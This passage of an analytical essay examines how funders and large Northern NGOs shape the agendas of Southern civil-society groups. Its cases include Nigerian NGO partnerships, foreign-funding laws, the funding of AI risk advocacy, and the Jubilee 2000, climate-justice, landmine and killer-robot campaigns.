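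The first Nigerian NGO represents around 200 local herders' associations, and the second works mainly on children and education. Neither seems to have needed this grant to survive. The herders' NGO had other projects and could raise some money and volunteers locally, and the children's NGO had twenty international donors and an income that peaked at $910,000 in 2014. Yet the herders' NGO reported that the Northern NGO trusted it to do its share of the work and did not interfere, while a manager at the children's NGO complained, "We were micromanaged and told what to do at every stage".

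Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi attribute the difference mostly to organisation and knowledge. The herders' NGO used several tactics:

- It brought its own written policies on procurement, finance and project management. Its director said that an international partner dictates to an NGO that has none, but will find a way to work with an NGO's existing policies.
- It emphasised that it knew the conflict and that its staff spoke the local languages.
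- It refused to quote artificially low costs in order to win projects.
- It was prepared to leave. According to its staff, it had often walked out of project meetings over conditions that contradicted its policies.

The children's NGO had no experience of peacebuilding, and its staff struggled to understand the project's goals. It did know one of the two states it worked in, but made little effort to impress this on the Northern NGO.

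The tactics had clear limits. The herders' NGO took part in designing the project but did not control the design, and the communities had no say in it. The NGO's director said it had refused another donor that wanted all the credit, yet it accepted a project that displayed only the Northern NGO's logo. Both NGOs to some extent accepted donors' terms in exchange for funding, a habit called the "donor dance".

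It is also hard to tell how much the tactics achieved. The herders' NGO was better qualified for this project, so the Northern NGO might have supervised it less closely even without these tactics. Most of the evidence about tactics comes from staff of the herders' NGO, who were recalling events from at least six years earlier, and only one interviewee worked for the Northern NGO.

### Do the tactics refute the dependence account?

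Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi argue that financial dependence may explain why Southern NGOs enter these partnerships, but not how the partnerships work afterwards. This seems right as an objection to a version of the theory based only on money, since two NGOs with fairly secure finances received very different treatment.

Pfeffer and Salancik's version is harder to refute because it counts other resources. Few organisations could have offered the Northern NGO the trust of 200 herders' associations, so the Northern NGO depended on the herders' NGO too and would be expected to make concessions. On this reading, the successful tactics confirm the theory, because they worked by making the Northern NGO aware of how much it needed its partner.

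If anything that gives an NGO influence can be counted as a resource after the event, no result could contradict the theory. A fair test would record beforehand how easily each side could replace the other, then check whether this predicted who won concessions. The Nigerian study was not designed to do this, and one of its details fits the theory poorly. The children's NGO was probably important to the Northern NGO because it was already present in Benue state. That presence may have got it into the project, but did not give it any independence there. Principal-agent theory explains this better, because the Northern NGO saw that its partner lacked procurement rules and relevant expertise, and watched it closely.

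Neither theory explains much about why Northern staff trust some people more than others. Kinsbergen, Been and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Keeps Development Partnerships Unequal* that racialised perceptions help sustain inequality alongside the funding arrangements. If so, a Southern NGO could have excellent policies and its Northern partner might still check every receipt.

Refusing money is the strongest tactic. The examples Rauh collects suggest that how much an NGO loses by refusing depends on its alternatives, which is roughly what resource dependence predicts. Some South African NGOs turned donors down several times before getting agreements on their own terms, including money for core costs. Ugandan NGOs in the same study were more likely to comply, or to resist quietly by sending in late or poor reports. The Comité Fronterizo de Obreras, a labour rights organisation, accepts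 money only from a few like-minded donors that ask for little paperwork. It has kept its independence, but is short of staff and has grown more slowly than it could have.

Most of these tactics also win an exception for one NGO without changing the Northern organisation's rules. Wellens and Jegers (2017, *Beneficiaries’ participation in development organizations through local partners*) interviewed 10 staff members and 19 partner representatives of one European NGO working in Southern Africa, and found that the partners were hardly involved in decisions at the European end. Indian NGOs got further with the World Bank in the early 1990s, in a training programme for women's enterprises that the Bank had proposed. The NGOs distrusted the Bank's intentions, so they turned their steering committee into an NGO, Udyogini, to negotiate as equals. The two sides agreed on payment schedules, the format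 and frequency of financial reports, and a jointly owned project document. The document alone took more than six months to negotiate. That is a long time for a campaign with a deadline, though a campaign could reuse the result with later partners.

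## How funders shape what NGOs work on

An NGO can negotiate good terms for a project and still wish that the project were about something else. Suppose that a women's group in Kampala runs a project on online harassment, and a foundation in Oslo pays for it. (Both are invented.) A critic might say that the foundation set the group's agenda, but the project could have come about in at least four ways:

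- Commissioning: the foundation wanted work on online harassment in Uganda and looked for a group to do it.
- Selection: the group already worked on online harassment, and the foundation chose it over groups with other concerns.
- Anticipation: the group would rather have worked on land disputes, but it read the foundation's website and proposed what it thought would get funded.
- Resemblance: after years of applying to foundations, the group has hired people with the skills and interests that foundations reward, and online harassment now seems to them an obvious subject for a women's group.

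Only commissioning involves an instruction from the foundation. With anticipation, the foundation may not know that it influenced anyone. Selection doesn't change any one group's priorities, but it can change what Ugandan NGOs as a whole work on, because groups concerned with land disputes get no grant and may close.

The finished project looks much the same in each case, so the best evidence usually dates from before the project began. If the group's strategy mentioned online harassment before anyone there had heard of the foundation, selection is the likely explanation. If the subject first appears in the foundation's call for proposals, commissioning is more likely. With anticipation, what members discuss among themselves differs from what they write in the application. A researcher could also ask the foundation whether it would have funded work on land disputes. If it would have, the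 group gave up its own priority because it guessed wrongly about what the foundation would fund. With resemblance, the group's hiring should change gradually and its new interests should outlast the grant, whereas a commissioned project tends to end when the money does. Researchers also need to follow unsuccessful applicants, because a study of grantees alone cannot show what selection left out.

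### Uganda, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Afghanistan

In Uganda, NGOs identified food and water shortages as critical needs while donors focused on paralegal training, which teaches people enough law to advise their neighbours (Dicklitch and Lwanga 2003, cited by Banks and colleagues). The donors may have had reasons for this, since an official in charge of a justice programme usually can't pay for wells, and a paralegal might help a family keep the land it farms. Still, the NGOs' view of what people needed most did not decide what got funded. The case does not show whether donors commissioned the paralegal projects or picked NGOs that already did legal work.

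The pressure on Sri Lankan NGOs to take up indigenous knowledge rights is easier to classify. It was commissioning rather than selection, because the donors were not looking for NGOs that already shared their interest. The pressure was unusually forceful, since NGOs that refused risked closure. The source for this case, Fernando (2003), is also more than twenty years old, and neither case shows how common such pressure is now.

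Suárez and Gugerty (2016) concluded that donors in Cambodia were more inclined to treat an NGO as legitimate if it had adopted managerial practices than if it emphasised its local roots. NGOs may be changing to resemble what donors want. But if donors gave more to NGOs that were managerial from the start, the sector would become more managerial without any NGO changing. Resembling a donor's idea of a good NGO can also help an NGO, as written policies helped the Nigerian herders' NGO.

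In Afghanistan, by contrast, a local NGO shaped what its funder paid for. The Women and Peace Studies Organization proposed a national network of local women peacebuilders, and an international funder, the International Civil Society Action Network (ICAN), paid for it. The network grew to more than 200 members. ICAN's fund was for peacebuilding, so it may have chosen this proposal because it already fitted the fund's purpose. That doesn't explain why ICAN later paid for Covid safety guidance, emergency relocation and help for households headed by women after an earthquake, each time because its partner had asked. The account comes from the Afghan organisation's founder, and Peace Direct's *Transforming Partnerships in International Cooperation* adapted it from ICAN's own annual report, where a grantee would be unlikely to criticise its funder. But the changes of purpose are specific, and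 they show that a funder can follow its partner's priorities if it wants to.

Some Northern NGOs let Southern partners choose the grantees, which means the partners have to turn some groups down. One such partner in the Democratic Republic of the Congo faced a backlash from groups it had not chosen, according to CIVICUS's *Funding Civil Society Freedom*.

### "Whoever pays sets the agenda"

The general argument needs four premises:

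1. Southern NGOs get most of their money from abroad.
2. They could not replace it with local money.
3. Foreign funders attach their own priorities to it.
4. Without it, the NGOs would work on something else.

**Dependence on foreign money.** The best evidence concerns local human-rights groups. In *Universal values, foreign money*, Ron, Pandya and Crow (2016) interviewed 263 leaders of such groups and other key informants from 60 countries, and concluded that the groups relied on international funds. There was very little earlier research. OpenGlobalRights' summary of the project mentions only two previous studies, one of Nigerian groups, most of which had foreign support, and one of Israeli groups, which got more than 90% of their budgets from Europe and the United States. It is less certain that other kinds of NGO, such as membership associations that collect fees, depend on foreign money.

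Southern and Eastern groups can depend on foreign money without getting much of it. *Human rights funding pivots in crisis* (Thomas and Miller, 2024) presents the Human Rights Funders Network's analysis of grants from 2020. The network, an association of foundations and other grantmakers, publishes its detailed figures years late. Human-rights funding reached a record $4.9 billion in 2020, and funders meant 17% of it, or $850 million, to benefit the Global South and East, which here includes eastern Europe. Groups based there received only 58% of that money, down from 64% in 2019, while groups based in the North received 99% of the money meant for the North. So about a tenth of all human-rights funding went directly to Southern and Eastern groups.

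Flexible funding, which recipients can spend as they judge best, was scarce in every region and made up 27% of all grant money. In both Latin America and North America, just over a quarter of the funding went directly to local groups in flexible form, compared with 6% in eastern Europe and Central Asia. These figures predate the recent cuts. The network expects human-rights funding to be $1.9 billion lower in 2026 than in 2023, according to Just Security's *Who will stand for human rights*.

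**Local alternatives.** Activists often told Ron and his colleagues that their fellow citizens would not pay for human-rights work. Very few of the 6,180 people surveyed in India, Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria had ever donated to a local rights group. Yet respondents mostly viewed human rights favourably and trusted these groups fairly well, so the surveys did not support the explanation that people regard human rights as a Western idea. Many people in poorer countries do give to charity, but mainly to religious organisations and causes such as soup kitchens and orphans.

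Ron and colleagues attribute this to what donors consider a proper object of charity. In the late 1990s, transnational activists convinced aid agencies that human rights belonged in development work, which made a lot of money available. Activists in the South did not make a similar effort to change charitable habits at home, because applying for foreign funding was easier. In repressive countries, a simpler explanation is that donors fear retaliation.

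They then ran an experiment in Mexico City and Bogotá, which Ron (2025) describes in *A Human Rights Funding Tragedy Foretold*. Interviewers gave people cash for completing a 40-minute survey, then invited them to donate some of it confidentially to a local human-rights group that, unknown to them, did not exist. People at all levels of income and education donated, and they tended to give more if the interviewer described the group as financially trustworthy or effective. This is good evidence that ordinary people are willing to give, but weaker evidence that their donations could sustain an NGO, because giving away part of an unexpected payment is easier than giving from wages, and visiting every donor at home for 40 minutes would cost far more than most of them would give.

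Local money may also come with more conditions than foreign money. Hussein Baoumi argues that local funding can make matters worse under authoritarian governments (OpenGlobalRights, *Local funding is not always the answer*). UN expert Gina Romero says governments increasingly use domestic funds to co-opt or control organisations, so she calls international funding the "only lifeline" for independent work on democracy, rights and environmental justice (Statewatch, *UN report warns of existential threat to civil liberties*).

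Most of the aid that governments send through NGOs is for projects the governments initiated. Foundations vary more. The Ford Foundation, a large US funder, complains that Northern NGOs still control agendas in international human rights. It has run a $54 million initiative to give Southern groups more influence, and a review of the initiative suggested that foreign money can sometimes be essential to these groups' impact, according to Alliance magazine. OpenGlobalRights' *Reducing dependence on foreign aid* points out that Southern human-rights groups often prefer foreign donors because those donors are too far away to interfere much. A local business donor might try harder to influence which officials the groups criticise.

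NGOs seem to have become less independent as foreign funding has fallen, the opposite of what one would expect if foreign money mainly took away their independence. EU SEE, a consortium that monitors conditions for civil society, worked with two partners to survey 195 organisations in 68 countries. Its report, *1 in 3 civil society groups say funding cuts have threatened their survival* (2026), found that more than half had lost at least a quarter of their budgets since early 2025, and one-third said they had less autonomy to set their own priorities. Losing one funder probably makes an NGO more anxious to please the rest, but political pressure also increased over the same period, so the cuts may not be the only cause. The organisations with the most varied funding reported the worst disruption, which complicates the standard advice to find more funders. Having several funders may help an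 NGO bargain with any one of them, but it gives less protection when many of them cut budgets at once.

**What NGOs would do otherwise.** The weakest premise is that NGOs would choose different work without foreign funders. The surveys by Ron and colleagues suggest that foreign funders and local publics often want similar things from human-rights groups, as Duck of Minerva's *Bottom's Up* points out. Where local people do not support the cause, foreign money may protect an agenda that a group already has. Outright International's *Breaking Point* (September 2026) surveyed 229 LGBTIQ organisations in 94 countries, of which 203 had lost funding since January 2025. LGBTIQ groups can sometimes get money from a government that protects their rights, or from private donors where the public is sympathetic, but groups with neither relied heavily on foreign funders. Of the 203, 36% thought they were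 likely or very likely to have to close within a year. Outright found respondents partly through its own grantees and networks, so the percentages may not apply to all such groups. But organisations that expect to close rather than switch to a more popular subject presumably did not take up LGBTIQ rights only to please foreigners.

Foreign funders still select which causes survive in someone else's country. But without their money, the local government and wealthier citizens would do the selecting, and a despised minority would have little chance with either. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about which NGOs grow and which disappear. The claim that funders change what NGOs want needs evidence from inside each organisation, and the Sri Lankan case is a better example than most.

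### Foreign-funding laws

Governments can also shape NGOs' agendas by restricting their funding. A law Ethiopia passed in 2009 barred groups that worked on politically sensitive subjects, including human rights and democracy, from getting more than 10% of their funds from abroad. By 2011, according to Ron, the number of registered NGOs had fallen from 3,800 to 2,059, and the number working on human rights from 125 to 12 or 13. Some of the missing groups may have survived by describing their work differently, which registration counts wouldn't show. Either way, the law removed human rights from the agenda of most Ethiopian NGOs without banning work on it. Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, but by then other countries had adopted similar ones.

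Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, an NGO must register with the home ministry before it accepts foreign money regularly, and the ministry can suspend or cancel the registration. An Indian NGO that accepts a small foreign grant for a controversial campaign may therefore endanger the foreign money that pays for its clinics. Since 2020, recipients have been allowed to spend at most 20% of foreign money on administration and have not been allowed to pass any of it on to other organisations. A Northern coalition that wants to fund ten small Indian groups therefore can't send the money through one larger NGO, and each group must be registered itself.

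Foreign-agent laws also put an NGO's reputation at risk. Russia's law, for example, makes organisations label their publications as the work of a "foreign agent", so readers see the label before the findings. Even without such a law, a minister can point to an NGO's foreign grant instead of answering its argument. Nearly half of the organisations in the EU SEE survey had seen new restrictions on foreign-funded groups or investigations of them.

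Governments have an argument for such laws, since many democracies forbid foreigners to donate to election campaigns and it is reasonable for citizens to want to know who pays for an effort to change their laws. Requiring NGOs to disclose their funders would meet that concern, but a 10% limit on foreign funding for human-rights groups mostly protects the government from criticism. In a report to the United Nations (2026), the UN expert on human-rights defenders considers that laws prohibiting or heavily taxing foreign funding for defenders directly breach the UN's Declaration on Human Rights Defenders.

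### Who pays for AI risk campaigns

No reliable figure exists for how much money goes to campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, or for how much of it reaches Southern organisations. The available numbers cover single funders and usually combine campaigning with technical research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $34 million in 2025. About 86% of this, or roughly $29 million, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That post sorts the grants by subject, so someone would have to sort them by country to work out the Southern share. Doing this for every large funder, and tracing the money passed on by intermediaries, would produce a usable estimate.

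Research seems to attract more money than campaigning. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* argues that AI safety funders favour research and demand too much of advocacy projects. It is an appeal for donations to advocacy, so it is likely to stress the shortage, though it also accepts that its main example, the Center for AI Policy, made mistakes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) mentions a single $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit funded by the foundation Coefficient Giving. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes in 2025, although the grant may cover several years. Some of the money for political work goes to American elections (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026).

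The funders publish their priorities. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn's, which include certification of data centres, speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. An applicant in Nairobi can easily read this list and anticipate what he wants to fund. If her proposal then asks for off-switches, she may be following the bulletin rather than asking for something she already wanted. A coalition that wants to learn what Kenyan groups think about AI should ask them before telling them what it funds.

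The donors' wealth is also closely tied to the AI industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, are both heavily invested in AI, and lists employees of leading AI companies among the other sources of money. These ties are more likely to make funding unstable than to lead donors to protect the industry, since veto committees and off-switches would be unlikely to benefit shareholders. A crash in AI shares would reduce most of the funding at once, much as one government's decision did to human-rights groups in 2025. The source of the money could also expose Southern partners to criticism at home. An Indian NGO that accepts money from American technology fortunes to argue for limits on AI could expect critics to say that it is helping American companies stay ahead.

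### Why few civil-society groups work on AI

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society organisations, asked groups whether they try to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated. Only 17% did, according to *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. The real share doing this work is lower than 17% if groups interested in AI were more likely to answer the survey.

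Respondents blamed a lack of money and expertise, which are connected because specialists are expensive. A Ugandan organisation said it could not afford to attend the main forums, and a Nigerian respondent said there were too few local experts to audit AI systems for bias. Secrecy also makes the work harder, with 45% of respondents citing a lack of transparency about when and how AI is deployed and 38% about how the systems work. Groups in restrictive countries risk retaliation if they question police surveillance, and one organisation in Afghanistan avoids direct advocacy on AI for this reason. Travel costs, visa rules and the dominance of English make it harder to take part in international meetings. More funding would help with several of these obstacles but not with the fear of retaliation, which a foreign grant could make worse.

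Disha Verma, who works on AI policy in India at the Tech Global Institute, told CIVICUS that, in her experience, funders inside and outside India pay generously for work with AI companies, for AI safety institutes, and for "red lines and guardrails". But when researchers ask whether the police or the welfare system need AI at all, she said, "There is no money for that research". They may also be called anti-national, because many Indians take pride in the country's AI programme.

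Verma is describing selection by funders, and hers is one person's account. Researchers could check it by comparing the proposals that funders of Indian AI work accepted with those they rejected. If she is right, an AI risk coalition could find plenty of Indian partners for its red lines and wrongly conclude that Indian civil society cares most about red lines. The two agendas overlap, since a ban on mass surveillance is a red line that would also keep one kind of AI out of policing. But a group that wants no AI in welfare offices would have to leave its main demand out of its funding application.

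## Who chooses a global campaign's demands: debt, climate and weapons

A group that wants no AI in welfare offices might find a funder, but it would still need allies abroad to start an international campaign. A few large organisations, such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, have the contacts and reputation to attract those allies. Researchers call these organisations gatekeepers because their support largely determines whether a cause gets international attention. A Southern group has to persuade a gatekeeper to take up its subject, and even then the campaign may demand something other than what the group asked for.

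### How causes get past the gatekeepers

In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), the political scientist Clifford Bob argues that local movements compete for scarce NGO support, which goes to "the savviest, not the neediest". The competition is large. A 2001 survey that Bob cites counted 382 conflicts worldwide, from wars to violent political disputes.

One of Bob's two main cases is the Ogoni, a people of about half a million in Nigeria's oil-producing delta. In 1990 their leaders demanded political autonomy and a share of the oil revenue. Foreign NGOs showed little interest in a minority's dispute with its government. The writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and other leaders then emphasized Shell's oil spills more, which gave environmental NGOs a reason to help. Bob titled his chapter on them "From Ethnic to Environmental Conflict". The Ogoni had complained about pollution from the start, so they were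 not misleading anyone. But supporters who joined because of Shell had no particular reason to care about autonomy.

NGOs have to be selective. An environmental charity's donors gave their money for the environment, and its staff cannot investigate every conflict. Keeping their selection criteria secret is harder to defend. According to Bob's appendix on *NGO Standards for Supporting Local Movements*, the criteria are often unwritten, and only key staff know them. A movement that fails on an unwritten criterion can't tell whether to improve its application or try another NGO.

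Charli Carpenter, also a political scientist, studied the choice from the gatekeepers' side. She and her co-authors held focus groups with people who work on "human security", which includes arms control, human rights and humanitarian aid. When asked in general terms how organisations choose issues, participants mostly talked about what donors, governments and the media cared about, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. When asked about specific neglected issues, they also said that some were too controversial, too hard to measure or in conflict with causes the network already supported. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants judged specific issues mainly by the nature of the issue and by relations within the network. Funders are therefore only part of the explanation, and an NGO with plenty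 of flexible funding might still reject an issue because it would annoy an ally.

Smaller organisations often wait for a gatekeeper to move first. Carpenter's book on these decisions, *"Lost" Causes*, argues that people promoting a new cause must win over the "hub" organisations at the centre of a network, and that their chances depend on social ties, as she explains on Duck of Minerva. This disadvantages an organiser in Lusaka who has never met anyone at Human Rights Watch. Some scholars, including the political scientist Wendy Wong, do see benefits in central control of the agenda.

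### Debt: "unpayable" or "illegitimate"?

Jubilee 2000 began in London in 1996, when British churches and NGOs called for a one-time cancellation of the poorest countries' "unpayable" debts by the end of 2000. Its director, Ann Pettifor, drafted and edited early publications, according to Advocacy International's *Jubilee 2000*. The organisers then looked for members in indebted countries, partly because they feared being seen as another movement for the poor without the poor, as *Well-Adjusted Debt*, a history of the campaign, puts it.

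Jubilee 2000 originally demanded the cancellation of "unpayable" debt, but African activists who joined in 1998 thought the main problem with the debt was that it was "illegitimate". The two criteria can lead to opposite results. Suppose a dictator borrows $1 billion to arm his police, and the elected government that replaces him can just afford the repayments. The debt is illegitimate, but the original demand would not have helped this country because it can pay. The demand would have helped a country that took on a legitimate debt to build a port, borrowing sensibly, and then could not repay it because the price of its copper collapsed.

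The remedies differ too. If a debt is unpayable, campaigners ask the creditors to forgive it, and the creditors can attach conditions, whereas the debtor can repudiate (refuse to pay) a debt that is illegitimate. At the time, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank offered relief through the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative. Governments had to follow the lenders' economic programmes for six years to qualify, which typically meant cutting public spending and privatising state companies. Many of the African organisers had spent years opposing these programmes at home.

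In March 1999, Southern delegates in Johannesburg demanded total debt cancellation, reparations and the scrapping of HIPC, but they accepted conditions that representative civil-society groups in the indebted countries had developed. Their declaration, the World Council of Churches' *Freedom from Debt = Freedom from Domination*, also called for a global movement "led by the South".

Southern members of Jubilee 2000 succeeded in changing its formal demand. *Transnationalism, Power and Change* (Somers, 2014) describes the only meeting of all the national campaigns before 2000, held in Rome in November 1998. Under strong pressure from the South, the meeting extended the demand to debts that countries had in effect already repaid, debts for badly designed projects, and debts run up by repressive regimes. But Jubilee 2000 had no international body that could enforce the new text, and Northern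 lobbyists tended to return to the old one.

Some members of the American campaign went further and met about once a week to draft a bill that would improve HIPC, because they thought Congress would never agree to scrap it. After Representative Jim Leach introduced the bill in March 1999, African activists wrote to Congress opposing it. They also told the American campaigners that it was "unthinkable" to propose such a law without consulting them first. Pettifor later criticised the bill as well, so the dispute was not simply between North and South.

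In June 1999, G7 leaders meeting in Cologne agreed to cancel more debt for more countries. They halved the qualifying period to three years but kept the economic conditions. The British and German campaigns cautiously welcomed this as a first step without consulting Southern campaigns, which saw nothing in it to welcome. That November, about a hundred Southern delegates founded a separate network, Jubilee South. The delegates intended to work "with, not for" Northern campaigns, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Jubilee South summit* (1999). The network's leading members came from Argentina, South Africa and the Philippines, which were not poor enough to qualify for HIPC and had little to gain from the original demand.

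A shared decision-making body might have prevented the split, but Pettifor thought it "delusional and utopian" to try to build one. A German campaigner told Somers that it would probably have killed many people's motivation. Another comment from Germany questioned why citizens should need anyone's approval to pressure their own government. They shouldn't need it if they speak only for themselves, but the American bill would have affected which economic policies Zambians had to live under, and its drafters used the name of a campaign that Zambians belonged to. The Southern activist Keet argued in *The international anti-debt campaign* (2000) that Northern campaigners should take their main lead from Southern groups. A less demanding rule would have been to consult those groups before proposing a law.

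Josselin (2007), in *From transnational protest to domestic political opportunities*, notes that people often describe the debt campaign as the most successful of its kind. Creditors had scheduled relief for only four countries by the end of 2000, but by then 22 had pledges and 11 had actual savings, according to Christianity Today. Relief came slowly. A few years later, In These Times' *Discrediting the Creditors* put the total at $36 billion out of a potential $100 billion. In 2005 the rich countries promised to cancel all the debt that countries completing HIPC owed to the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Bank, but the conditions remained.

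Jubilee South's results were smaller but closer to what it had asked for. At a meeting in Dakar in December 2000, Northern campaigns agreed to work on illegitimate debt, though not on repudiation or reparations. Norway cancelled about $80 million of debt in 2006 because it accepted part of the blame for a bad lending programme. In 2008 Ecuador stopped paying about $3.2 billion of bonds that a government audit had called illegitimate, then bought most of them back at roughly a third of their face value. Somers, who took part in the Irish campaign, credits pressure from debt campaigners for the progress on illegitimate debt. This is plausible for Norway, but Ecuador had also just elected a left-wing president who wanted to stop paying regardless of the campaign.

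There was also a serious case against the Southern demand for repudiation. Walker and Nattrass (2002), in *'Don't owe, won't pay!'*, argue that repudiation would probably have seriously harmed investment and growth in South Africa, where most of the government's debt dated from after apartheid. Northern campaigners who refused to support repudiation may therefore have been right about some countries, but they were in a weak position to decide for those countries.

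The split came five months after Cologne, so it cannot have weakened that agreement, and creditors later cancelled more debt. The split probably strengthened the wider movement on illegitimate debt, an issue Northern campaigns had raised before but not made their central argument. Neither network got rid of the conditions.

### Climate: better carbon markets or none

Environmental NGOs, mostly European and American, founded the Climate Action Network (CAN) in 1989 to lobby at the United Nations climate talks. It soon had Southern members and regional branches, some of which tried early on to change how campaigners described the problem. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, objected to an American think tank's ranking of countries by emissions because it treated methane from poor farmers' rice fields the same as car exhaust. They argued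 that everyone should have an equal share of what the atmosphere can absorb.

Carbon trading divided the network. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a German power company could pay for a wind farm in India and count the avoided emissions towards its own target. Many CAN members had doubts about this, but they lobbied for stricter rules once governments had adopted it, such as excluding wind farms that developers would have built anyway. Critics wanted to abolish such offsets because they let the German company go on burning coal. Like the debt campaigners, the two sides disagreed over whether to improve an official scheme or reject it.

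CAN's members aimed for consensus, which gave Southern members only partial protection. Any member could object to a proposed position, but an objection could not make the network adopt the opposite one. Large members such as the Environmental Defense Fund in the United States had promoted emissions trading for years, so a Southern member could perhaps stop CAN from praising carbon markets but could not get it to campaign against them. The Southern member therefore passed the outcome test for a decision role only on proposals it wanted to block.

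At the UN talks in Bali in December 2007, Jubilee South, the Malaysia-based Third World Network, the peasant movement La Vía Campesina and other organisations founded a rival network, Climate Justice Now! (CJN!). They wanted to leave fossil fuels in the ground, reject offsets, and have the North pay for the damage it had caused. The last demand adapted the debt campaign's argument that the South was really the creditor.

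The split between CJN! and CAN was only partly one between South and North. Friends of the Earth International, whose secretariat is in Amsterdam, helped found CJN!, and many Southern NGOs stayed in CAN. Southern interests also differed from one another. China and India earned more from offsets than any other countries, so an Indian NGO could reasonably prefer better rules for offsets to abolishing them.

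Leaving CAN allowed the critics to address governments without its agreement, because the UN climate secretariat also recognised CJN! and divided the environmental NGOs' speaking time between the two networks. The networks also used different tactics. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Jennifer Hadden showing that some climate groups took up protest while others kept to conventional lobbying. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, CAN's members mostly lobbied delegates, while CJN! helped to organise a march whose participants tried to hold their own assembly at the conference centre.

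Copenhagen ended without a binding treaty, but the split is hard to blame, because the largest emitters disagreed about who should cut emissions and would probably have done so whatever NGOs said. CJN! did not win its main demand either. The 2015 Paris Agreement allows a new form of carbon trading, and its preamble notes only that the concept of climate justice is important "for some". CJN! faded after a few years, and a successor network took over its share of the speaking time.

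Its ideas had more success. CAN now talks about climate justice too, and it later appointed a South African, Tasneem Essop, as its executive director. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund for countries damaged by climate change, which both camps had supported. But small island states had asked for something similar as early as 1991, and disastrous floods and storms had strengthened their case. The split helped the critics be heard, but it had no clear effect on what governments agreed.

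### Weapons: landmines and killer robots

In 1992 six NGOs from the United States, France, Germany and Britain launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and formed its steering committee. They had already settled the main demand, a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading antipersonnel mines. During the 1990s they added national campaigns from Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa to the committee.

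These campaigns did not get to choose the demand, but they had little reason to oppose it. People in mined countries wanted fewer mines, and the ban did not require them to accept anything like the creditors' conditions. Disagreement over priorities was more likely, because a ban on new mines does not help a Cambodian farmer whose field is still mined. The 1997 treaty addressed this by requiring governments to clear their mined land and asking those that can afford it to help victims. It is hard to say how much Southern committee members contributed to these provisions, because British mine-clearers and American survivors also pressed for them.

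The International Campaign to Ban Landmines shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its American coordinator, Jody Williams. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the award for the campaign. Rae McGrath, a British mine-clearance expert, gave the campaign's Nobel lecture, and Williams gave her own. Northern experts therefore explained the solution, with a Southern survivor representing the problem, but one ceremony is weak evidence of who made the campaign's decisions.

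Southern governments had a clearer influence. When the United States asked for exceptions at the final negotiations in Oslo, including one for the Korean peninsula, African governments were among those that refused. The treaty might well have been weaker without them. More than 160 countries joined it, though several European ones have recently left because of the threat from Russia.

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, shows how much can depend on one gatekeeper. Campaigners had been raising the issue since about 2004. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why Human Rights Watch gave it so little attention until 2012, and why other organisations joined so readily once Human Rights Watch took the lead. Her research on hubs suggests that they joined because a smaller NGO risks less by backing a cause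 that a respected organisation has approved.

Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from its launch in 2013. The other members of the first steering committee had their headquarters in Europe, North America or Japan, and a Latin American network, SEHLAC, joined later. The campaign first demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Around 2021 it began to ask for a ban on some, including those that target people, and rules to keep the rest under meaningful human control. Article 36, a British committee member, had promoted meaningful human control since 2013, so the change seems to have come more from Northern experts than from the committee's wider membership.

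Carpenter also asks why campaigners wanted to ban a weapon that did not yet exist, while armed drones and depleted uranium were already a concern. The campaign excluded drones with a human operator, although American drones had by then killed people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. There were practical reasons for this. Governments give up a weapon more easily before their armies rely on it, and a narrow demand is easier to explain. But an NGO in north-west Pakistan would probably have put drones first. It could have joined the campaign and spoken at its events, but the campaign would not have covered its main concern.

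Neither arms campaign split. Groups with other priorities could work separately, as opponents of uranium weapons did in their own coalition. This avoided public quarrels but also meant that nobody forced the leading organisations to reconsider their choice of subject, the way Jubilee South did in the debt campaign.

Southern governments have again gone further than Southern NGOs on the steering committee could. In 2013 Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban, and most that followed were Southern. In 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a binding treaty. Such support helps a campaign show that its demand is not just a Northern one. It doesn't show that Southern NGOs influenced the demand, because a government can reach the same position for military reasons, such as fear that richer countries will get the weapons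 first.

### Campaigns that Southern groups started

All three campaigns began mainly with Northern organisations that later looked for Southern partners, as in Pallas's inverse boomerang. Jubilee 2000 fits this pattern closely. The Southern partners in such a campaign have bargaining power because the Northern NGOs need them, but they join after those NGOs have chosen the goal.

These campaigns also became famous partly because large Northern NGOs ran them, so they are a poor guide to how often Southern groups lead. The usual history of the debt campaign starts too late. Somers begins with protests in Peru in 1976, and the Freedom from Debt Coalition in the Philippines was challenging the legitimacy of debts in the 1980s, years before campaigners in London chose the word "unpayable".

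In Mozambique, the national farmers' union objected in 2012 to ProSavana, a plan by the Mozambican, Brazilian and Japanese governments to develop commercial farming on land that small farmers used. Other Mozambican groups joined, and they found allies in Brazil and Japan who pressed their own governments. The Mozambicans had already decided what they opposed, and their foreign allies did not replace that position with one that would win support more easily. The programme ended in 2020, partly because of the campaign and partly because Brazil's economic and political crisis had weakened it.

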